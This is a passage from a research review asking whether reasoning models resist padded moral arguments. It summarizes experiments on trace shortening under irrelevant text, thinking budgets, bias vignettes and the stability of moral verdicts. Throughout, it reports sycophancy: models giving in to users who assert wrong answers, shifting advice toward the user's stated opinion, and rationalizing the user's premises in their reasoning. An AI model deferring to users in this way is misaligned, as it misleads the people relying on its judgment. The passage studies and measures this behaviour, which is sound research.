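Deliberation can help overall even if some traces are rationalizations. On Feng and colleagues' questions without correct answers, reasoning stopped Qwen2.5 from siding with the user in 624 cases and caused it to do so in 86. Someone who read only those 86 traces would miss the larger benefit. Failures in direct answers are also harder to notice because there is no reasoning to criticize. But the balance depends on the model. Reasoning stopped Claude 3.5 Sonnet from siding with the user in 7 cases and caused it to do so in 615.

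Barez and colleagues discuss a stronger defense of deliberation, that models need intermediate steps to solve difficult problems. In those cases, the trace is part of the computation that produces the answer. This defense applies less clearly to a dilemma with two options, which a chat model can answer immediately. Deliberation may also help for reasons unrelated to the trace's content. In one study they cite, adding meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, enabled models to solve problems they had previously failed.

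Even a clear overall benefit from deliberation wouldn't show that reasoning models discount length more, because a model can become harder to persuade in general while the effect of length stays the same or grows. The effect could grow if deliberation usually exposed the gap in a short argument but more often led the model to rationalize a long one.

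## How long inputs change deliberation, and whether more deliberation helps

An argument can also influence a verdict by changing how much the model deliberates. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found that reasoning models write much shorter traces for a mathematics problem when unrelated text comes before it, and that most of what they leave out is checking. If a long moral argument has the same effect, padding could persuade a model by reducing how much it checks, without making the argument look stronger.

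### Longer prompts, shorter traces

Rodionov and colleagues gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The models attempted each problem on its own, then again after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, which the prompt labeled as old data.

| Model | Trace, problem alone | Trace after Shakespeare | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 tokens | 11,876 | −51% | 73.8% → 64.0% |
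| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | −43% | 74.5% → 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | −32% | 72.7% → 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | −21% | 74.8% → 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23,090 | 19,879 | −14% | 82.8% → 80.3% |

Reasoning traces also usually got shorter when the prompt contained a second problem, or when the model had just solved an unrelated problem in the same conversation.

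Much shorter insertions can also have an effect. On an easier set of problems, a few hundred extra tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning traces by 18%, and longer insertions shortened them by about half. The 400-word racehorse message is roughly 500 tokens longer than the 40-word one, so a similar effect is plausible.

The effect was stronger with thinking mode on. Shakespeare shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 53%, from 8,003 tokens to 3,762, but shortened its replies by only 19% with thinking off. In the Olmo 3 family, the chat model's replies grew by 26% while the reasoning model's traces shrank by 22%. A long argument might therefore shorten a reasoning model's deliberation more than a chat model's. That could make *D* negative, as under the advocate prediction, but for a different reason.

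### What the shorter traces leave out

The models wrote almost as much as before to reach a first answer. For Qwen3-32B, the text before the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, while the text after it, where the model reviews its work, shrank by 36%.

Rodionov and colleagues tested whether the model simply had less reason to recheck its work in traces written after Shakespeare. They took nearly finished traces, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had Qwen3-32B rewrite that part with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt, keeping the rest of the trace identical. The model ended its deliberation within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no inserted text, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. The share of continuations containing "wait" fell from 11% to 5%.

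The inserted text also made the model more confident in the same reasoning. Qwen3-32B rated unfinished traces that it had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt. It gave the highest rating to 41% of these traces when the plays were absent and to 85% when the prompt contained 16,000 tokens of the plays.

Qwen3-32B's traces mention the plays only briefly and describe them as irrelevant, yet the plays still affected how much checking the model did. A user's padding may likewise make a trace shorter and less careful, even when it is described there as irrelevant.

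Rodionov and colleagues then tried to restore the missing checks. They added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of traces written after Shakespeare, and let the models continue either with the plays still in the prompt or without them:

| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| After Shakespeare | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Told to check again, plays kept | 68.3% | 68.5% |
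| Told to check again, plays removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |

When told to double-check, Gemma regained most of the accuracy it had lost if the plays were removed, but less than a quarter if they were kept. Qwen regained little either way, and with the plays kept it gained only about three problems out of 400. Telling a model to double-check therefore helps little while the distracting text remains in the prompt, as a user's long message would.

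### From mathematics to a padded moral argument

Suppose a model is given the racehorse argument and first drafts the answer that the man may give the money to the hospital. With the 40-word version, it might then check whether promises bind for any reason besides disappointment and lost trust, but with the 400-word version, it might stop at the draft. Padding would then raise the persuasion rate because the model stopped before considering the objection.

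But the first draft could also be the model's original verdict, that the man must keep his word. Stopping early would then preserve that verdict, and the longer message would persuade *less*. The direction of the effect depends on which answer the model drafts first and how often it reverses that answer when it reconsiders.

Shakespeare is also an imperfect stand-in for padding, because a model can ignore the plays and still have the whole problem, whereas a padded argument contains premises the model needs. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with more relevant text, mathematical lemmas and their proofs, traces became slightly shorter still, so being on topic doesn't prevent the effect. But the lemmas were still separate from the question, and the models didn't have to evaluate them.

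Models may reason more when a prompt contains text that is easy to mistake for useful information. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant documents, old chats or misleading passages written for each question to 11 sets of tasks. The more closely the added text resembled the question, the more reasoning tokens the models used and the less accurate they became. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output. A padded premise about promises closely resembles the question about the promise, so the model might spend more tokens on it.

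Mathematics also differs in having right answers, so it is possible to tell whether the missing checks mattered. Some models may also do little moral deliberation to begin with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 tokens per call in Madur's moral scenarios, compared with thousands for most models on the olympiad problems.

### Thinking budgets and actual thinking

If long inputs can reduce deliberation, an obvious response is to request more of it. Kraishan recorded what happened when the requested ceiling rose from zero to 8,192 tokens. These are the average numbers of reasoning tokens per call:

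| Requested ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude's thinking never exceeded the ceiling, but it stayed far below the higher ones. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token ceiling in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%. Part of the problem was that the service passing requests to the companies converted a ceiling for GPT-5.1 into a general effort level, so three different requests produced the same amount of thinking.

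Other settings are better at lengthening deliberation. In *HireWatch* (2026), which tests whether models comply with US employment law, moving from low to high effort roughly tripled the length of Claude Sonnet 4.6's thinking, from 908 characters to 2,954. But asking for more effort in the prompt may not lengthen thinking at all. Rodionov and colleagues prompted Qwen3.5-27B for "absolute maximum" reasoning effort, and its average trace on the problems alone went from 28,771 tokens to 28,755.

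### Does more thinking weaken irrelevant influences?

Kraishan's 30 decision problems, or vignettes, covered six biases known from research on people, with five vignettes for each. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself. The others were framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation bias. Seven models answered each vignette ten times per condition on a numbered scale. The bias score is

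$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

where μ<sub>T</sub> and μ<sub>C</sub> are the average answers with and without the irrelevant feature, *n* is the number of options, and *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. If an anchor raises the average answer from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.2. Kraishan compared the sizes of the scores, ignoring their signs.

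The reasoning models scored slightly higher than their chat counterparts in all four model families. The pooled difference of 0.031 has a *p*-value of .157 and a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074. Typical scores were between 0.25 and 0.3, so even the end of the interval most favorable to reasoning, −0.010, would be a small improvement. Reasoning is therefore unlikely to have a large average benefit on vignettes like these, but it could do moderate harm.

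Bias also did not reliably fall as models used more thinking tokens. For Claude, the only model whose thinking the ceiling clearly controlled, each doubling of tokens changed the size of the bias by a negligible 0.003. GPT-5.1's bias grew significantly with more tokens, but its thinking was effectively either off or on, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of different amounts of thinking. Qwen3's bias fell by an estimated 0.066 per doubling, which would be substantial, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any vignette.

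These results give little basis for predicting whether thinking helps against padding. Length was not one of the six biases tested, and those six behaved very differently. Anchoring shifted answers in the human direction in every model, while framing shifted them the other way. The study also used only five vignettes per bias, too few to show reliably whether thinking helps against any one of them.

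The score also has weaknesses. Its size can't be negative, so ordinary randomness in a model's answers makes it larger, and thinking may change how random the answers are. Some shifts may also not be mistakes. Kraishan notes that one would expect the large reversal on loss aversion from a model that simply chose the option with the higher expected value.

One instruction did seem to reduce anchoring. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell on all five vignettes, by an average of 0.015 from a typical level of about 0.16. The reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .057). Kraishan contrasts this with extra thinking, which had no reliable effect. But a benefit that small would be hard to detect in the thinking comparison too, so the evidence that restating works better than extra thinking is weak.

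A similar instruction for moral arguments would be to list each distinct premise once before giving a verdict. For the racehorse message, this would reduce the threefold repetition to three claims. But restating the user's premises may also lead the model to argue from them, as in the influenza trace.

Other experiments show that extra thinking can help or hurt, depending on the task and the model. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. The simple answer often appeared in its reasoning before it returned to the distracting figures. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed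 much less with reasoning length. Longer reasoning did not cause a similar drop in accuracy on several existing arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant details.

In a preliminary experiment in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a profit mandate influenced o4-mini less when the model reasoned more. The mandate shifted its results by about 20 percentage points at low and default reasoning effort, but by only about 3 at high effort. The experiment had only ten trials per condition, so it needs repeating on a larger scale.

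### The length of a trace and what it checks

Thinking seems to help most when it lets a model check the disputed claim. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user insist on a wrong answer to a logic puzzle three times. They measured how hard the answer was to refute by the fewest clues needed to rule it out. Each pair of questions used the same puzzle and clues, so the prompts were almost equally long, but one wrong answer contradicted a single clue and the other took at least four clues to refute. With reasoning off, all eight models gave in more often when the answer was harder to refute, by between 7 and 43 percentage points, so the difficulty of the check mattered even when the input length hardly changed.

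Yang and colleagues retested two models at maximum reasoning, and neither ever accepted the user's answer to these puzzles. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna had accepted it 12.5% of the time on the harder questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 19.2% of the time. Claude ran out of tokens on some of the largest puzzles, but its rate fell by 7.8 points when counting only conversations completed in both settings. Reasoning also increased Luna's solve rate on these questions before the user objected, from 24% to 98%, so it usually had its own answer to defend.

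Personal choices, such as whether to relax with a bath or a walk, can't be checked this way. Claude endorsed the user's preference in 44% of these conversations with reasoning off and 25% at maximum reasoning. Luna's rate barely changed, from 91% to 90%. Agreement isn't clearly a mistake here, so Claude's decline isn't necessarily an improvement.

Moral arguments contain both kinds of claim. A model can work out whether the racehorse conclusion follows from its premises, and more thinking may help it tell a valid argument from its invalid counterpart. It is harder to settle whether promises bind only because breaking them does harm, and a longer trace on that question may just contain more argument for one side.

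The number of reasoning tokens alone is a poor guide to whether a model has checked its answer successfully. On a set of graduate-level science questions, adding an unrelated exchange earlier in the conversation shortened Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning traces by 74%, but its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On the same questions, adding Shakespeare's text to the prompt shortened gpt-oss-120b's traces by 66%, and its accuracy fell by 21 points.

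Restoring the length of a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily restore its accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues retrained a small Olmo model on examples that included irrelevant text. Before retraining, adding 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation shortened the model's reasoning traces by 40%. After retraining, it shortened them by only 9%, but accuracy still fell by about 6 points, compared with 5 before.

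*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) directly compared trace length with sycophancy. It tested five models that take both images and text on questions about clocks, medical images, mathematical figures and photographs of people. After a model answered a question correctly, a user asserted a wrong answer. The correlation between trace length and giving in was weak, and it was positive for some models and kinds of pressure and negative for others.

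Because Islam and colleagues didn't control the length, differences in difficulty between questions could still hide a benefit from longer thinking.

Islam and colleagues did, however, change what the traces contained. For three of the models, they took questions on which the model had abandoned its correct answer under every kind of pressure, and replaced its trace with the correct one it had produced before the user objected. The user's claim stayed in the prompt. This restored the correct answer for 79% of the questions about mathematical figures, but only 31% of those about medical images. They suggest that the trace matters more when the answer comes from a multi-step derivation. Many moral verdicts may be closer to the medical case, in which a model can adopt the user's answer even when its trace contains sound reasoning.

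An experiment on padded arguments should therefore record the content of each trace as well as its length. In the racehorse trial, the important thing to record is whether the trace includes the possibility that the man is bound simply because he gave his word. A 2,000-token trace could miss this point by discussing only the hospital ward, even though 200 tokens could be enough to cover it.

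## Deliberation and the stability of moral verdicts

Deliberation can help a model resist a bad argument about a mathematics problem or a logic puzzle, because the model can work out the correct answer for itself. The racehorse case has no agreed answer. Experiments on moral questions therefore mostly measure stability, meaning whether a model keeps its verdict after a change that gives it no reason to switch.

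### When there is no correct answer to recover

On a factual question, a misleading message competes with chains of reasoning that lead to the correct answer, which training has made more common. In the racehorse case, one chain starts from the promise and supports giving to the horse, while another starts from the children's lives and supports giving to the hospital. Each may be sound given its starting point, and a longer trace won't necessarily show which starting point is right. If the model finds a gap in the user's reasoning, that removes only one argument for the hospital, and there may be others.

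Mistakes are also harder to identify in moral verdicts than in factual answers, because a model that changes its verdict about a promise may be responding to a good argument. Researchers therefore change features that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and count how often the verdict changes.

A model's flip rate can fall without its judgment improving, however. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small reasoning model from Google's Gemma 4 family to write moral arguments that it rated highly itself. After training, reversing the order of two options changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. When it read everyday conflicts told from each side in turn, it agreed with both narrators in 44% of cases, hardly fewer than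 before. Similarly, a model could consistently ignore the length of moral arguments and still judge them badly.

### The same models with thinking on and off

Madur asked five models for verdicts on 100 moral scenarios, three times with thinking on and three times with it off, and compared the majority verdicts. The models also picked the ethical framework they had used from six options, such as utilitarian (judging by outcomes) and deontological (judging by duties).

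| Model | Verdict changed | Stated framework changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

Some of these changes are probably random. Even within one setting, a model's three verdicts differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and its three framework labels differed on 4 to 22. Because the label has six options and already varies this much, it would change more often than a yes-or-no verdict even if thinking had no effect. The results therefore only weakly support Madur's conclusion that thinking changes the rationale more often than the verdict. Claude's 1% is also hard to interpret, because Claude deliberated little even with thinking on.

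Thinking seemed to bring the models closer together on difficult cases. With thinking off, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios and split on the other 21. On those 21, the average number of agreeing pairs of models, out of 10 possible, rose from 5.4 to 6.7 with thinking on. But Madur selected these scenarios because the models had disagreed with thinking off. Some of that disagreement would have been due to chance and would have disappeared in any second round of answers. On four of the 79 unanimous scenarios, one model dissented once thinking was on. Altogether, the disputed scenarios gained about 27 agreeing pairs and the unanimous ones lost 16, out of roughly 1,000. Madur notes that the improvement on disputed scenarios would not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

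Two smaller tests changed features that should be irrelevant. In one, the models judged ten dilemmas in two wordings. Claude and DeepSeek gave matching verdicts on all ten with thinking off but on only nine with it on, and the other three models were equally consistent in both settings. In the other test, Madur varied details such as a person's nationality, age or religion across three versions of ten dilemmas. Thinking reduced the number of dilemmas with inconsistent verdicts from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Each difference is only one or two dilemmas, so these results hardly favor either prediction about length.

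Nobody argued with the models in this study, so it shows only how thinking affects a first verdict. A length experiment could use only dilemmas on which both thinking settings give the same first verdict. If Madur's rates are typical, this would exclude fewer than one in ten dilemmas.

### Instruction formats and re-checking

Verdicts were less stable in a study that changed how models had to answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. The study varied the format without adding moral information, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict or moving the instructions to a separate system message.

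Four reasoning models judged a sample of 1,200 posts, most of which the researchers had edited slightly. The models' verdicts flipped 19.4% of the time overall, from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. Deliberation clearly didn't make the verdicts independent of the format, and whether it reduced that dependence is less clear. The four chat models in the study changed 22% to 28% of their verdicts between any two of the structured formats.

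Comparisons between models from the same developer conflict. DeepSeek-R1 changed 18.7% of its verdicts, while the chat model DeepSeek V3 changed 27% when the explanation came first and 19% when the instructions were moved. Claude with extended thinking changed 18.3%, more than the 13% and 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without it. Even these comparisons are rough, because the chat models' figures come from only 100 unedited posts.

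Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also point out that 19.4% is far above the 12.4% of verdicts that chat models changed when the researchers edited the posts themselves. That comparison is biased against the reasoning models, because the 1,200-post sample they were tested on had a much higher proportion of unstable cases. The sample contains equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, and two of them, "everyone" and "no one", flipped about half the time in the chat models. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those flipped only 9% of the time.

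The researchers then had a model search 9,831 reasoning traces for re-checking, defined as testing the conclusion against the facts, reconsidering an initial view or trying another interpretation. In cases with re-checking under all three formats, the verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% in cases with no re-checking under any format.

It would be easy to conclude that second thoughts make models inconsistent. But difficult cases could produce the same pattern even if re-checking had no effect at all. Suppose that verdicts agree across formats in 90% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, whether or not the model re-checks. Suppose also that models re-check mainly when a case is hard, so that hard cases make up 75% of the cases that are always re-checked and 20% of those that never are. The agreement rates would then be

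$$0.75 \times 20\% + 0.25 \times 90\% = 37.5\%$$

$$0.20 \times 20\% + 0.80 \times 90\% = 76\%$$

These are almost exactly the observed rates. Re-checking might even make hard cases more stable than they would be without it, and the comparison would still make it look harmful.

Other results support this explanation. When one model re-checked a case, the others re-checked it 85.2% of the time, although only 45.8% of all traces contained re-checking. Models also disagreed with one another far more on the cases that prompted the most re-checking. The researchers conclude that ambiguity in the case triggers re-checking.

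A fairer test would run the same case many times and compare the runs in which a model re-checked with those in which it didn't. An even better test would insert a prompt to re-check into a random half of the traces, so that the model's own uncertainty wouldn't determine which traces received it. This matters for padding because long inputs reduced re-checking in the mathematics experiments. If they do the same for moral arguments, we can't tell from the correlation whether verdicts would become more or less stable.

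The same problem affects a study that links unstable reasoning to persuasion. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had models reason about moral questions in four steps and identified the main ethical framework in each. The framework changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and fewer than a fifth of the traces kept one framework throughout. Unstable traces were 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasive attacks as stable ones. Switching frameworks may weaken a model's resistance, or difficult cases may cause both the switching and the susceptibility.

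Switching frameworks is not always a defect. In a separate experiment, the step-by-step format raised agreement with the benchmarks' labels from 53.8% to 60.8% when models could choose their frameworks, but it gave no benefit when they had to use only one. In the racehorse trial, a shift in the trace from the duty to keep a promise to the children's welfare may be part of proper deliberation. It could also be the point at which the model starts following the user's argument.

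### Small talk, stated opinions and longer conversations

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Google DeepMind, simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks a reasoning model for advice on one of 200 dilemmas and gives a reason for an action and a reason against it. The four models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with their default thinking settings. A judge model rated each piece of advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

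An irrelevant turn about something like the weather had no effect on the models' final advice, but a relevant new fact changed it by as much as 0.66 points on average. For example, a user advised to expose unethical practices at a resort might reply that there was no internet connection and that they were leaving in two hours. The models therefore weren't ignoring everything the user added, although Claude barely responded to new reasons for acting in dilemmas faced by AI systems.

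This is the filtering that the first prediction describes, but small talk, like the remark about hiking in the judging experiments, is much easier to filter out than padding. The small talk comes in its own message, is about a different subject and supports neither side, whereas the padding in the racehorse argument is mixed in with the premises and always favors the hospital. A model that dropped everything off topic would still keep the repetition.

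The experiment also had no condition with thinking off, so it can't show that deliberation made the models ignore small talk. Chat models may ignore it just as well, which would leave deliberation little to improve. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva inserted one irrelevant sentence, often about the weather, into a Reddit dilemma, chat models changed 8.1% of their verdicts, about as many as when they judged the same text again.

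The models were less successful at ignoring the user's opinion. In some conversations, the user said early on whether they thought they should take the action. GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models shifted their final advice toward that view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude showed no significant shift. The averages are small, but advice on individual dilemmas moved by as much as 1.5 points. Another judge model detected more language justifying the user's preference in these conversations, especially in the reply right after the user stated it. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy, because the reasons change along with the advice.

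Here too, without a thinking-off condition, it is impossible to say whether deliberation reduced this shift or helped to produce it.

The study's test of conversation length is closer to the racehorse trial. The user gave the two opposing reasons either together in one message or in separate messages, with a reply from the model in between. Depending on the model, switching between these formats reversed the advice in 10% to 24% of cases, and changing the order of the reasons reversed it in 13% to 22%. The models gave more weight to the later reason when the two came in separate messages, but order made no significant difference when both came in the same message.

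Some of these reversals may be random variation, because Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once. But random variation wouldn't consistently favor the later reason, so spreading out the reasons does seem to affect the advice.

Splitting the user's case across two messages doesn't make it longer. Most of the additional text comes from the model, which now gives advice before the user has presented both sides. In the racehorse case, the user might describe the promise, get advice to keep it, and only then mention the children. Any change in the verdict could come from that early advice or from which reason came last. In the padding experiment, the user's argument comes last whether it has 40 words or 400, so an advantage for the latest message should affect both versions about equally.

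*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024) tested whether one chat model could talk another out of its decisions on 100 ambiguous moral dilemmas, in conversations of two to ten turns. Decisions changed slightly more often in longer conversations. The exception was Mistral 7B, apparently because the models stopped playing their assigned roles when conversations ran longer. But each turn could add new arguments and another request to reconsider, so the increase can't be attributed to length.

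The ambiguity of a dilemma had a much larger effect. When Llama 3.1 70B tried to persuade Claude 3 Haiku, Claude's probability of choosing a given action shifted by an average of 0.49 in ambiguous dilemmas, but by only 0.06 in clear ones. A length experiment that used only clear dilemmas could therefore find no effect because the models' choices rarely changed.

### Short counterarguments on a seven-point scale

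*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) recorded partial changes in models' ratings of moral dilemmas after they were given counterarguments. Eight models first used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate 78 dilemmas, including whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others. The researchers then reminded each model of its answer and gave it a one- or two-sentence argument for a specific position on the other side of the scale.

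Models moved more readily toward nearby positions. On average, they closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the argument recommended a position one or two steps away, but only 7% to 24% when it was at least four steps away. A trial that allows only a yes or no answer would miss many of these smaller movements. For example, padding might make a model less certain that the man must keep his promise without making it say that he may break it.

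Wang and Koch treated length only as a possible confounder. When they adjusted for each argument's length, tone, rated persuasiveness and other features, the effect of distance changed by just 3% to 19%. Differences in length therefore don't explain why distant positions were less persuasive. But the arguments were all so short that the data can't show what would happen if one were ten times as long.

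The experiment can't show the effect of deliberation either. For seven of the eight models, the researchers read the answer from the probabilities of the first token, before the model could write any reasoning in the reply. They estimated the eighth model's answers by sampling it 20 times, but did not compare thinking modes.

Results on factual questions may not transfer to moral ones. In a follow-up test, Wang and Koch repeated the distance experiment with 17 factual items and four models. Three models showed no significant effect of distance, and Qwen-3.7-Max didn't move toward the suggested answers at all. With so few items, the test could have missed a modest effect. But the results are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models are easier to persuade on opinion questions, and with Feng and colleagues' finding that they are more sycophantic when a question has no correct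 answer.

The reminder of the model's earlier answer may also affect the results. In another part of the study, models were generally more influenced by a position when the prompt presented it as their own previous judgment. Yet the Claude models that Suttle and Lillis tested on hard legal cases showed the opposite effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger thinking budget, changed its decision in 55% of trials when the prompt included that decision, but in only 11% when it didn't. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, since including the decision turned the argument into a user's objection. Scripting the model's first verdict to give both thinking modes the same starting point could therefore make the model less or more likely to change its verdict, depending on the model.

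### The closest evidence to a direct test

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have varied both the length of ethical arguments and whether the model reading them deliberates. The closest evidence comes from the judge that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used to train their model. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the same ethical framework, then compared every pair. It could deliberate for up to about 3,000 tokens before each verdict, and was instructed to consider 15 aspects of argument quality and not to be influenced by length.

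The judge still favored longer arguments. Before the researchers applied a length penalty, an argument one standard deviation longer than the average for its group of eight received a training signal about 0.30 standard deviations higher. Neither deliberation nor an explicit instruction removed this association, which counts against any strong claim that deliberating models disregard length in moral arguments.

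The judge's preference for longer arguments doesn't show that it rewarded padding, because those arguments may have contained more reasons. One of the 15 criteria is whether an argument answers foreseeable objections, which takes space. The judge was also rating quality, not deciding whether to adopt a conclusion. It always ran with thinking on, so its preference for length might have been even stronger without deliberation.

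The same study includes some evidence about when longer deliberation might serve to defend a position. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave their models posts from people seeking everyday advice and recorded whether each reply accepted the user's framing of the problem. In the main model they trained, the odds of accepting that framing were 1.48 times as high for each additional 100 words of thinking. There was no such association before training, or in a version whose training had also directly shaped its thinking, although that version thought longer and accepted the user's framing more often than the main trained model.

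The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use whatever premises the prompt contains. If so, whether a model uses deliberation to challenge a user's argument or to build on it could depend on how it was trained. But the evidence is correlational, and some posts may both require more thought and make the user's framing harder to reject. The models also come from single training runs of one small system.

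Newer models don't show a uniform effect of deliberation on moral choices either. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) measured how often models put protecting a particular subject ahead of the physical consequences of a choice, comparing thinking-effort settings within several models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. Several models did this less often at higher settings, but there was no consistent trend across all of them. The comparison tested how models weigh the features of a case, so it can't show how they would respond to a padded argument about it.

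The missing experiment would cost about $160, plus something for the extra text in the long arguments. Under the assumptions used earlier, detecting a 5-point difference between two length effects takes about 2,010 dilemmas, each run once in each of the four cells, for roughly 8,000 trials. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva have already collected 2,939 dilemmas. Each trial needs two verdicts. The estimate assumes the average price Madur paid, which was about $30 for 3,000 calls to five models, or one cent per call.

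Writing the arguments would be harder, because somebody would have to check that each padded version adds no new reasons. The experiment also couldn't include models whose thinking can't be turned off, although researchers could compare their low and high effort settings.
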